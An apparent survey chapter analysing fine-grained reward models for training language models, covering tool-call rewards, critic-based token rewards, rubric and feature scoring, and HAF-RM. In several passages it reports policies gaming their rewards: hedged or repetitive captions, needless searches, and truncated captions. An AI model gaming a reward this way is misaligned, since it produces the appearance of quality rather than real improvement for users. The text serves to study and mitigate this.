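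The study trained policies directly, without a separate reward model, so it is only indirect evidence that such pairs would improve one. But it does show that richer data can require a different loss. Ordinary DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on the single edits because the two texts in each pair were nearly identical, so CH-Wang and colleagues had to use a variant designed for highly similar pairs.

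### Scoring an agent's tool calls

An agent that searches the web or runs code also works in steps, and a reward based only on its final answer can penalize good steps. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for a nobleman's paternal grandfather. The policy sensibly searches for the nobleman's father first, but then gives the father's name as the answer. Because that answer is wrong, an outcome reward makes the policy less likely to repeat the search.

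The Tool-call Reward Model scores each tool call separately. The labels came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which judged whether each call was necessary and whether it was well made. A call got a 1 only if it passed both tests. Human annotators checked 100 sequences of calls and found the labels 89% accurate on each test. About 10,000 labelled sequences were enough to train a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

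During reinforcement learning, the policy received a small reward at the end of each call, plus the usual outcome reward for a correct answer. Ma and colleagues compared this with the outcome reward alone, using both PPO and GRPO with two policy sizes for each task. Average scores rose by 1.2 to 2.2 points on questions that needed searching and by 1.5 to 2.2 points on mathematics with code. The gains were modest but consistent, and the scorer added about 9% to the time per training step.

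The paper also includes a control that Fine-Grained RLHF lacks. Ma and colleagues used the DeepSeek-R1 data in several ways to train a policy with 3 billion parameters, and averaged its scores over seven sets of search questions:

| Reward during PPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.8 |
| Final answer and one learned score for the whole sequence | 29.9 |
| Final answer and the call scores combined into a single verdict | 33.6 |
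| Final answer and a reward after each call | 34.9 |

Call labels helped a little when the policy received them as one combined verdict, and more when it received each label at the relevant call. On these figures, giving each label at its call accounts for more than half of the gain. The differences are small, and confirming them would take repeated runs.

Ma and colleagues also tried labeling a call by whether it can lead to a correct answer, much as Math-Shepherd labels steps. The policy trained with these labels scored 31.9, below the one trained without call rewards. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that such labels are a poor guide to whether a step is good.

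Badly chosen labels also did harm. When the scorer rewarded well-made calls even if they were unnecessary, the policy averaged almost four searches per question and scored 31.1. It scored 32.3 when the scorer rewarded necessity alone, and it beat the outcome reward only when the scorer used both criteria together.

GRPO produced the opposite problem. It compares each reward with the average of a group, and later calls tend to score lower because earlier mistakes carry over. For example, if first calls average 0.9, third calls 0.5 and all calls together 0.75, a third call that scores 0.6 is better than usual for its position but below the overall average, so training discourages it. The policy learned to make fewer calls. Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing third calls only with other third calls, which raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%.

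All of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and the sequences are short, with at most five searches or three code runs. Ma and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work and say they have not solved how to label very long sequences reliably.

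## Critic models, separate attributes and rubrics

Human labels on parts of an answer are slow to collect, and they cover only the answers that annotators read. A language model can produce similar labels for less than a cent per answer and can keep producing them as the policy changes. Some developers use it as a critic model, which writes or locates criticisms that a program turns into rewards. Others have it rate qualities such as accuracy and readability separately, or check each answer against a rubric.

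The obvious worry is that a language model can't point out an error it doesn't recognise, however carefully its developers organise the checking.

### From criticism to token rewards

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, developed an early method of this kind, known at first as DRLC and later as RELC. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer, and an ordinary scorer rates the whole of it.
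2. The critic reads a description of the task, a few examples, the answer and, optionally, the scorer's rating.
3. The critic picks out the phrases that made the answer better or worse.
4. A program gives every token in a good phrase +1, every token in a bad phrase −1, and all other tokens 0.
5. PPO trains the policy on a weighted sum of these rewards and the scorer's rating.

The reward for token t is

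r_t = α₁ · r_ex(t) + α₂ · r_in(t),

where r_in is the critic's reward and r_ex is the scorer's rating, which counts only at the last token. For a task about writing positive text, α₁ was 1 and α₂ was 0.2. Suppose the scorer rates a text −2, and the critic marks a bad phrase of four tokens and a good phrase of two. The bad tokens get −0.2 each, the good ones +0.2 each, and the last token also gets −2, for a total of −2.4. A long phrase counts for more than a short one under this rule, so a clumsy ten-token phrase would cost ten times as much as a wrong year that takes up one token.

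Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with GPT-3.5 as the critic. On prompts that tend to lead to negative text, the policy wrote positive continuations 59% of the time, compared with 43% after PPO with the scorer alone. In a separate test on toxic language, the chance of at least one toxic text among 25 continuations fell from 4.4% to 0.7%. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.050 with the critic, compared with 0.081 when the toxicity scorer ran after every sentence, as in Fine-Grained RLHF.

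The critic raised the average score of summaries from 3.25 to 3.88, but the reward model gave these scores, so the increase could reflect reward hacking. Human ratings are better evidence. Five hired raters assessed summaries of 200 posts and preferred those from the policy trained with the critic for their coverage, coherence and factuality.

To test whether the critic's choices mattered, Cao and colleagues rewarded random tokens at about the same rate as the real critic did. This did not help, so the policy evidently benefits from where the rewards are placed and not just from getting more of them.

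A critic that is consistently wrong could do more damage than a random one, because its errors would all push the policy in the same direction. The scorer's rating limits some of this damage because the critic has the smaller weight. But Cao and colleagues kept the critic fixed during training. They point out that a better policy is harder to criticise, and suggest training the critic as well.

### A reward model that writes its own criticism

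*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy only on marked phrases and the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, without the scorer's rating. GPT-4o first reasoned about an answer, wrote a paragraph of criticism and quoted the phrases the criticism was about. For a summary, it could quote at most two good phrases and two poor ones. A reward model with 8 billion parameters then learned to produce the same criticisms and quotations.

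During PPO, this reward model reads each new answer, and a program looks up the quoted phrases in it. The program then gives each token +1, −1 or 0, as Cao and colleagues did. Writing δ_t for the reward of token t, the basic update to the policy is

Σ_t δ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t is the answer before token t. This makes rewarded tokens more probable and penalised tokens less probable. PPO also passes some of each reward back to earlier tokens. The wording of the criticism never enters the formula, so it can affect the policy only through the phrases that the reward model quotes.

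In the earlier sentence about the bridge, Fine-Grained RLHF placed the penalty for the wrong date at the full stop, whereas Text2Grad can place it on "1934". But if the reward model misclassifies the date as correct, it may quote "opened in 1934" as a strength. The policy will then learn to write the wrong date more often, and no other score corrects the mistake.

The table compares Text2Grad with PPO using one reward per answer. In the version without reasoning, GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its judgement. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one.

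| Task | PPO | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming, average of four tests (%) | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval (%) | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Without the reasoning step, the policy did worse than PPO on programming and chat. On programming, it even scored below the original model's 61.1%. Training on detailed rewards can therefore make a model worse when the critic marks the wrong things.

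Wang and colleagues also varied the labels for the summaries:

| Source and form of the labels | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Labels on individual tokens, covering about 70% of them | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o phrases, full reward only for nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| GPT-4o phrases, reward shrinking along each phrase | 0.253 |
| Human feedback, equal reward along each phrase | 0.286 |
| GPT-4o phrases, equal reward along each phrase | 0.291 |

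Labelling most of the tokens gave by far the worst result, well below ordinary PPO. Many of the labels fell on verbs and function words that had little to do with summary quality. GPT-4o's phrases covered only about 30% of tokens. The difference between GPT-4o and human feedback is too small to support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o is better, but it seems to be an adequate and much cheaper substitute on this task.

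The trained reward model made many more errors on some tasks than on others. On programming, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor were ones GPT-4o had also marked, and it found 71% of GPT-4o's poor tokens. On open questions, the figures were 46% and 22%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing an error matters less than marking a good token as poor, because a missed error leaves a token without a reward, while a false one can push the policy in the wrong direction. By that standard, the 46% on open questions is a poor result. But some of the disagreements may be harmless, since two critics can quote different but equally reasonable phrases. When people checked 100 examples from each task, they accepted 82% of the judgements on open questions and 94% on programming.

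GPT-4o probably benefited from seeing the test results and error messages for each program it criticised. For open questions, it had only its own knowledge. Labelling for all three tasks cost about $73, and the reward model added 9% to 11% to the time for each training step.

Written criticism can also go directly to the policy. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that reads the record of an agent's work and produces its reasoning, a short criticism and an overall score. The agent can use the criticism to revise its work, learn from the score, or do both. The version that did both reached 43.7% on GAIA and 46.2% on WebWalkerQA, two benchmarks for agents.

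### Comparing single claims about an image

A long image caption contains many separate claims, and a policy can avoid false ones by making fewer claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward that counts omissions as well as false claims. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption that it wrote earlier. It lists the differences between the captions, checks each one against the image, and records the type and severity of any error in either caption. The judge uses the reference to find points to check and does not assume it is correct, since both captions can be wrong on the same point.

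A program then calculates the reward. Let D be the number of differences, E_A the weighted errors in the policy's caption, E_B those in the reference, and W the largest severity weight. The paper tests two rewards:

relative reward = 1/2 − 1/2 · (E_A − E_B) / (W · D), with the fraction limited to the range from −1 to 1,

own-error reward = 1 − E_A / (W · D).

The default weights are 1 for a minor error, 1.25 for a medium error and 1.6 for a severe error. Suppose the judge finds five differences. The policy's caption has one minor error and one severe error, so E_A is 2.6, and the reference has one medium error, so E_B is 1.25. W · D is 1.6 × 5 = 8, which gives a relative reward of about 0.42 and an own-error reward of about 0.68. If the judge finds no differences, a neutral reward replaces both formulas, because a perfect score would favour captions that say very little.

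The researchers compared these rewards with a single overall score from the same judge, keeping the training images, starting policy and training settings the same. The table gives results on a separate captioning benchmark.

| Reward during training | Average score | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Overall score, judge sees only the image | 65.8 | 31.1 |
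| Overall score, judge also sees the reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Claim comparison, own errors | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Claim comparison, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |

Policies trained on an overall score soon wrote much shorter captions. They made fewer false claims but left out more facts, and they became worse at counting objects. The judge with the reference had the same evidence as the judge in the claim comparison, so the difference between them comes from how each used it.

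Claim comparison still involves a trade-off between false claims and omissions. With equal severity weights, captions from the relative reward averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, they averaged 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts. Developers still have to choose how to balance the two kinds of error, as they do with the weights in Fine-Grained RLHF.

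The judge makes mistakes too. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and found 87% of them correct. Its counts of false claims correlated moderately with those of GPT-5.2 (0.54), and its counts of missing facts less so (0.33). Omissions are harder to judge because the judge has to decide what a caption ought to mention. In one set of captions, the judge found 1.52 false claims per caption when it had a reference caption and 0.97 when it didn't. Gemini also counted the false claims and omissions in the final evaluation, so any systematic error in its judgement could affect both training and testing.

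### Scoring named qualities

A critic model selects what to criticise. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) instead chose 13 qualities in advance, such as helpfulness, factuality, readability and level of detail. A language model scores an answer on each quality using a separate prompt. The answer's length can serve as a 14th feature.

Go and colleagues then used ordinary preference pairs to learn how much each feature matters. If R(y) is the list of feature scores for answer y, rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the model is

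P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( Σ_c λ_c · (R_c(y₁) − R_c(y₂)) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, except that training adjusts only the 14 coefficients λ_c, not the language model. The reward for a single answer is Σ_c λ_c R_c(y).

One of their examples is a request for some history of the Mona Lisa. The first answer attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and the second to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. The table uses GPT-3.5's scores for the three features with the largest coefficients.

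| Feature | Coefficient | First answer | Second answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |

The contributions add up to 0.522, so these three features alone would give the first answer a 63% chance of winning. A developer can see that accuracy accounts for about half of its lead and detail for none of it, whereas an ordinary reward model would give only the total.

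To test for reward hacking, Go and colleagues repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-model experiment, choosing the best of up to 256 answers. The gap between each model's score and the gold score widened as the number of answers grew, but it opened later and widened less for the models with named features. Go and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to 16 answers because of the cost.

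They also trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and checked whether the two models still agreed on the answers that one of them had selected. The models with named features agreed much more closely than ordinary reward models did, and needed only about 500 comparisons to become consistent. These models have only 14 coefficients, so they have little capacity to fit noise in the data.

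But agreement between two models that use the same feature scores can't reveal errors in those scores. If GPT-3.5 rates a false statement as factual, both models use the wrong score. Best-of-N is also a mild test, since it only selects from answers the policy would have written anyway. A policy trained for thousands of steps against the same prompts might learn which phrases earn a high factuality rating. The experiments support slower reward hacking under best-of-N selection, but provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

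*Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds the features automatically. Its features did as well as the same number of hand-picked ones, and did better when it used more.

### Adding one quality to an overall score

*ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept an ordinary reward model and used a separate score, for a single quality, only on answers that were already good. Its main test reused the questions, starting policy and three scorers from Fine-Grained RLHF. UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, provided the overall score.

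To choose which quality to score, they first generated two answers to each training question and counted how often each scorer ranked them differently from UltraRM. They kept factuality, which differed least often, and dropped relevance, completeness and length, because they reasoned that conflicting rewards make training unstable. But this procedure may reject a scorer that catches UltraRM's mistakes. For example, if UltraRM favors polished answers with wrong dates, a scorer that detects wrong dates will often rank the answers differently.

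The reward for an answer with overall score h and factuality score f is

r = h if h is below the threshold, and r = w · h + σ(f) otherwise.

Lai and colleagues rescaled h and set the threshold at 0.6, which about 30% of the starting policy's answers passed. With w = 1, an answer with h = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 however accurate it is. An answer with h = 0.7 gets about 1.43 if f is 1 and 0.97 if f is −1. Because σ keeps the bonus positive, passing the threshold always increases the reward. The factuality scorer scores each sentence, so longer answers may get a larger bonus, which could explain why the average length rose from 88 to 98 tokens.

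| Reward during training | Overall score | Share of factual sentences | Wins for ALaRM, GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.608 | 0.736 | 59.1% |
| Factuality only | 0.538 | 0.752 | 49.2% |
| Simple sum of both | 0.598 | 0.738 | 54.0% |
| ALaRM | 0.617 | 0.752 | – |

Lai and colleagues averaged these results over three runs. ALaRM matched or beat each alternative on both training scores, but a simple sum did not. GPT-3.5 clearly preferred ALaRM to training on the overall score, but the other two win rates are within the variation between runs. These results suggest that the hierarchy is a sensible way to combine two rewards, but it may be no better than using the factuality scorer alone. The first two columns measure the training rewards, so they can't show whether the policy exploited them.

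### Writing pairs to differ in chosen qualities

Named qualities can also help create preference pairs. Researchers usually make pairs without annotators by sampling two answers and asking a language model which is better, but many of the resulting labels are wrong. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead generated one answer, decided whether the second should be better or worse, and then asked a language model to write the second with a list of qualities in the prompt. For a summary, the model might make the second version worse in coverage and accuracy.

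The table gives the accuracy of a small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, on held-out pairs from three datasets. PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, wrote the new pairs.

| Training pairs | QA Feedback (%) | UltraFeedback (%) | Reddit summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| RMBoost pairs | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Original pairs and pairs labelled by PaLM 2-L | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
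| Original pairs and RMBoost pairs | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |
| The same, without named qualities | 63.7 | 88.3 | 75.8 |

The new pairs were worse than the original ones when used alone, but adding them to the originals helped. Naming the qualities mattered, and on QA Feedback the whole gain disappeared when they weren't named. The jump of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback is unusual. The larger Gemini-Nano-2's accuracy on that dataset rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

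A label chosen in advance is right only if the model carries out the instruction. Making an answer less accurate is easy because any wrong year will do, but making it more accurate requires the right year. A model that can't supply it may replace one wrong year with another, and the label will still mark the new answer as better. Shen and colleagues had a language model check the finished pairs, but leaving out this check lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. They warn that the method relies on developers knowing every quality that matters when they write the prompt.

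### Rubrics for individual prompts

Go and colleagues ask the same questions about every answer. A rubric can be specific to one prompt. In a common version, a judge gives each item j a mark s_j of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

R = Σ_j w_j s_j / Σ_j w_j,

where w_j is the weight of the item. A rubric for the bridge question might give a weight of 3 to stating that the bridge opened in 1931, 1 to answering in the first sentence and 1 to staying under 100 words. The plain answer meets all three items and gets 1. The polished answer, which starts with the engineer and gives the wrong year, meets only the last and gets 0.2.

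Whoever wrote the first item knew the date. If the item were only "gives the correct year", the judge would have to supply the date, and the rubric would add no evidence. The evidence a rubric adds therefore depends on its source. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write rubrics for medical and scientific questions with the help of reference answers, so the items can include facts that the judge lacks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) takes its items from the user's instruction. Such a checklist helps the judge cover every requirement, and programs can check some of the items, as in RewardAgent. But it can include only facts contained in the instruction or in the model that writes the checklist.

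A policy can also learn to satisfy the items without improving its answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes two ways of gaming an itemised reward. A caption can avoid definite errors with phrases such as "might be" or "A or B", or it can repeat the same content in different words. The judge's instructions count both as errors, and the program further reduces the reward for captions with too many vague phrases. The needless searches by Ma and colleagues' agent were a similar case.

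### Stronger models and better use of the same model

Many of these gains depend on a stronger model than the reward model or the policy. Text2Grad trained its reward model on output from GPT-4o, and RMBoost trained its reward model on pairs that PaLM 2-L wrote. By the test in the first section, both methods change the data, because the original pairs did not contain the larger model's judgements. ALaRM, by contrast, only combines scores from existing reward models, although those models were trained on a great deal of labelled data.

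Go and colleagues measured how much a stronger model contributes. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared the chosen answer with a random one from the same 16. The ordinary reward model and one version with named features used the same language model, Flan-T5-XL, and the same preference pairs.

| Reward model | Wins on HH-RLHF (%) | Wins on SHP (%) |
|---|---|---|
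| Ordinary, Flan-T5-XL | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| Named features, Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 58.0 |
| Named features, GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 67.2 |

On HH-RLHF, most of the gain came from asking Flan-T5 separate questions. On SHP, a dataset of answers from online forums, asking separate questions made no clear difference, and nearly all of the gain came from GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 results come from a single trial. The version with Flan-T5 is close to a pure change in training, since it adds only the developers' list of features.

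A model can even improve by criticising itself. Cao and colleagues used Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, as both policy and critic in the toxicity test, while the scorer still rated each finished text. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 12.5% with the scorer alone and 3.7% with the critic added. When they only prompted Llama 2 to avoid toxic language and gave it an example, the chance was 30.9%. Llama 2 could evidently recognise toxic phrases that it would otherwise have written. A model has much more difficulty catching a false date in its own answer, because the error that produced the date will also make it look right to the critic.

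## HAF-RM: training the scorer and the language model together

Critics, rubrics and human labels on parts of an answer give a reward model information that its preference pairs do not contain. HAF-RM (Hybrid Alignment Framework) uses only the original pairs. Liu and colleagues train a network to score the answers in those pairs while also training it as a language model on them.

If this works, developers can improve a reward model using any preference dataset they already have. The finished model can score answers as quickly as an ordinary reward model.

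### Two output layers on one network

A language model consists of a large network and a final layer. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the text up to that point. The final layer uses the vector to give every possible next token a probability. A standard reward model replaces this final layer with a scoring layer.

HAF-RM keeps both layers. If φ is the shared network, F the scoring layer and K the word-prediction layer, then

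r(x, y) = F(φ(x, y)) and π(y|x) = K(φ(x, y)).

Each layer has its own loss. The scoring layer learns from the Bradley-Terry loss and the word-prediction layer from the DPO loss, while the shared network learns from both:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + α · DPO loss.

Liu and colleagues set α to 0.2 and the constant β inside the DPO loss to 0.1.

The earlier scores of 1.2 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the other give a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.371. If training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the other by 1, compared with the reference model, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. These differ by 0.3, so the DPO loss is 0.554. The total loss is 0.371 + 0.2 × 0.554, or about 0.482.

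Small changes in the probabilities of many tokens can add up. If the preferred answer has 80 tokens and the log-probability of each rises by 0.1, the answer's log-probability rises by 8 and the implicit rewards differ by 1.1. The DPO loss falls to 0.287 and the total loss to 0.429, even if the two scores stay the same.

For the DPO loss, developers must either keep the reference model running during training or compute its probabilities beforehand. After training, they need neither the reference model nor the word-prediction layer to score an answer.

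### Is one label per answer too little?

Liu and colleagues argue that standard training may supervise the shared network too weakly. The Bradley-Terry loss compares one score per answer and trains the network only through the scoring layer. The DPO loss uses the probability of every token, so it trains the network at every position in the answer.

On their project website, Liu and colleagues give a different reason. They write that a network taken from a well-trained language model already has nearly the right preferences, while the scoring layer has to learn from scratch. On this account, the DPO loss helps mainly by making training more stable. In the paper, they also suggest that the DPO loss may keep the network's internal representation from degrading. These explanations could all be partly right, but they differ on whether the shared network needs to learn more or needs protection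 from the training.

In the argument about weak supervision, every token is supervised, but tokens don't have their own labels. The DPO loss depends only on the total log-probability of each answer, so raising one token's log-probability by 0.1 changes the loss by the same amount whether that token is a false date or a comma. In the bridge example, if an annotator with an almanac rejects the polished answer, the loss pushes down the log-probabilities of "1934" and "engineer" equally. In Fine-Grained RLHF, by contrast, annotators marked where the errors were.

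There is also some reason to doubt that learning preferences through word probabilities leads to good judgement. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in the wording than models with a scoring layer do. As a result, they often generalise worse, even though both types can use the same data, loss and language model. Protecting the network may therefore be the better explanation. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that, when data was limited, a simpler loss that only makes preferred answers more probable worked better in this role than DPO.

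Liu and colleagues have evidence that the two layers learn related preferences. They generated answers with HAF-RM's word-prediction layer and with a separate DPO model. The answers were of similar quality according to a reward model that they treated as ideal, but HAF-RM's scoring layer tended to give higher scores to those from its own network. They also tried a negative α, which trains the word-prediction layer towards the rejected answers, and the scores became less accurate.

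The first of these results is useful but could cause problems. If a reward model overrates text that its own network would write, it may unfairly compare answers from different language models. A policy could also gain reward by imitating that style without giving better answers.

### What the proof bounds

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that HAF-RM should outperform standard training. Let D₁ be the average error of the scores, measured against an ideal reward model, and D₂ the average error of the word probabilities, measured against an ideal policy. Standard training minimises D₁ alone, while HAF-RM minimises D₁ + αD₂. The argument then has three steps:

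1. Take the standard model's network and fit the best possible word-prediction layer to it. HAF-RM's combined error can't be larger than the combined error of this model, because HAF-RM minimises that sum.
2. The standard model's score error can't be larger than HAF-RM's, because standard training minimises the score error.
3. HAF-RM's word-prediction error therefore can't be larger than the standard model's.

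Liu and colleagues go a little further and assume a gap ε greater than zero, on the grounds that optimising both objectives together is better than optimising one after the other. Their first inequality is then

D₂(HAF-RM) ≤ D₂(standard network with its best word-prediction layer) − ε/α.

This limits the error of the word-prediction layer, which a reward model does not use for scoring. It doesn't limit the error of the scores, and the second step even assumes that the standard model's scores are at least as good as HAF-RM's. Suppose the standard model has a score error of 0.20 and a word-prediction error of 0.50, for a combined error of 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.30. HAF-RM could have a score error of 0.21 and a word-prediction error of 0.40, for a combined error of 0.29. This is consistent with the argument, even though HAF-RM scores answers slightly worse.

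The second inequality concerns the shared network. If d_H and d_s are the average distances of HAF-RM's vectors and the standard model's vectors from those of an ideal network, it can be written as

g_min · (d_H − d_s) ≤ (g_max − g_min) · d_s + 2δ − ε/(αk).

Here g_min and g_max are the lower and upper bounds on how strongly the ideal word-prediction layer responds to a change in the vectors, δ limits the error of the trained word-prediction layer, and k is a constant from a linear approximation. HAF-RM's network is certain to be closer to the ideal only if the right-hand side is negative. With g_min = 1, g_max = 1.5, d_s = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the first two terms add up to 0.2, so ε/(αk) would have to exceed 0.2. Liu and colleagues assume that ε is positive but don't show that it is large enough. They also assume that the trained models are already close to the ideal ones.

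The more plausible way for HAF-RM to outperform a standard model is by overfitting less, which neither inequality covers. A standard model can have the lowest possible error on its training pairs and still do worse on new ones, and only experiments can show whether the DPO loss prevents this. Liu and colleagues call their argument an intuitive explanation. They mention theoretical justifications in the abstract on their website, but in the abstract published at ACL 2025, a language-processing conference, they rely on the experiments alone.

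### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models on five preference datasets. Two of them, Helpful and Harmless, are the halves of HH-RLHF and have about 13,000 training pairs each. Beaver Safe, a safety dataset, has about 48,000. Chatbot Arena, which contains users' comparisons of chatbots, has about 19,000, and Alpaca Human Preference has about 9,000.

The experiments used Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and two versions of Mistral with 7 billion each, Mistral base and Mistral Instruct. Only Mistral Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. All of Phi-2's weights were trained, while the Mistral models were trained with LoRA. The table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher score, with DPO scoring answers by its implicit reward.

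| Model and method | Helpful (%) | Harmless (%) | Chatbot Arena (%) | Beaver Safe (%) | Alpaca (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, standard | 64.3 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.0 | 58.4 | 69.5 |
| Phi-2, DPO | 69.7 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 87.8 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Phi-2, HAF-RM | 76.4 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 74.1 |
| Mistral base, standard | 72.6 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 50.4 | 67.1 |
| Mistral base, DPO | 64.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 91.7 | 53.8 | 69.8 |
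| Mistral base, HAF-RM | 73.0 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistral Instruct, standard | 76.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 56.3 | 73.2 |
| Mistral Instruct, DPO | 74.3 | 70.3 | 81.9 | 92.7 | 60.3 | 75.9 |
| Mistral Instruct, HAF-RM | 75.8 | 73.1 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 63.1 | 76.5 |

HAF-RM beat the standard method by an average of 4.6 points with Phi-2, 4.8 with Mistral base and 3.4 with Mistral Instruct. It was more accurate in 13 of the 15 comparisons and lost the other two by less than half a point. This is a good result for a change that needs no new labels.

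The gains are very uneven, though. HAF-RM gained 7 to 8 points on Beaver Safe with every model, but less than 1 point on Harmless, which is also about safety. Without Beaver Safe, the average gain with Mistral Instruct would be 2.2 points. Most of the gain with Phi-2 comes from Helpful and Beaver Safe.

Some of the standard models also look poorly trained. On Alpaca, standard Mistral base scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, and standard Mistral Instruct did worse than the much smaller Phi-2. If Liu and colleagues held out a tenth of the Alpaca data, as they describe, the test had about 970 pairs. The sampling error on each accuracy would then be about 1.6 points, so Phi-2's 2.4-point gain on Alpaca could be due to chance. They list only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

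Another problem with the Mistral comparisons is that Liu and colleagues trained HAF-RM with a learning rate of 0.00003 and the standard models with 0.00001. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so some of HAF-RM's lead could come from the larger steps. Both methods used the same rate on Phi-2, so the 4.6-point gain there is the fairest estimate of what the DPO loss adds.

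DPO alone is a strong competitor on these tests. With Mistral Instruct it averaged 75.9%, only 0.6 points behind HAF-RM, and it won on Beaver Safe with all three models, by 4 to 6 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to DPO fitting the data in a concentrated way. The predictability of the wording varied less among Beaver Safe's good answers, and among its bad ones, than it did in the other datasets. Across the datasets, DPO did better relative to the standard method where this variation was smaller. This is plausibly because word probabilities are a good guide when all the safe answers sound alike, for example because many are refusals.

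HAF-RM gets part of this advantage from its DPO loss. Its scores still come only from the scoring layer, and Liu and colleagues leave combining the two layers' outputs to future work. This would be easy to test because the model already has both layers, and Beaver Safe is an obvious place to try it.

They also trained reward models on an even mixture of the five datasets. HAF-RM again had the best overall accuracy. DPO was much less accurate on Chatbot Arena and Helpful than when it was trained on each dataset separately. It seems to learn the most prominent pattern in a mixture and miss the others, which makes it less suitable for training a general reward model.

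### Judging answers from other datasets

A reward model has to score answers unlike those it trained on, because the policy changes during training. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on others. Models trained on one chat dataset (Alpaca, Chatbot Arena or Helpful) scored answers from the other chat datasets, and models trained on one safety dataset scored answers from the other. Both kinds also scored answer pairs on related topics from RewardBench. The table gives HAF-RM's lead over the standard method, in percentage points.

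| Training dataset | Phi-2, related datasets | Mistral base, related datasets | Mistral Instruct, related datasets | Phi-2, RewardBench | Mistral base, RewardBench | Mistral Instruct, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | +1.2 | +4.9 | +8.4 | +1.4 | +20.3 | +32.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.4 | −2.2 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +21.0 | +3.0 |
| Helpful | +0.9 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +6.1 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| Beaver Safe | +5.6 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
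| Harmless | +1.5 | +1.9 | +2.4 | −0.4 | −3.8 | +2.7 |
| Average | +1.6 | +0.9 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +6.8 | +7.8 |

HAF-RM is ahead on average in every column but lost 9 of the 30 comparisons. On the related datasets, its average lead is only 1 to 2 points, well below its lead on held-out pairs from the training dataset. All three models did worse with HAF-RM after training on Chatbot Arena.

The larger averages on RewardBench come from a few cases where the standard model did badly. Mistral Instruct trained on Alpaca scored 91.6% with HAF-RM and 58.8% with the standard method. Without that case, HAF-RM's average lead with Mistral Instruct falls from 7.8 points to 1.6. The paper also reports an average lead of 8.35 points for Phi-2 on RewardBench, but that is the sum of the five differences, and their mean is 1.67.

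DPO did far worse than either method. Liu and colleagues write that nearly all of its results were around 50%, which would mean that it had lost all ability to judge unfamiliar answers. However, subtracting the reported differences from HAF-RM's accuracies gives DPO an average of 42% to 54% on RewardBench, depending on the model, but only 14% to 19% for five of the six models trained on Alpaca or Helpful. Those five scored far below chance, which means they usually chose the worse answer.

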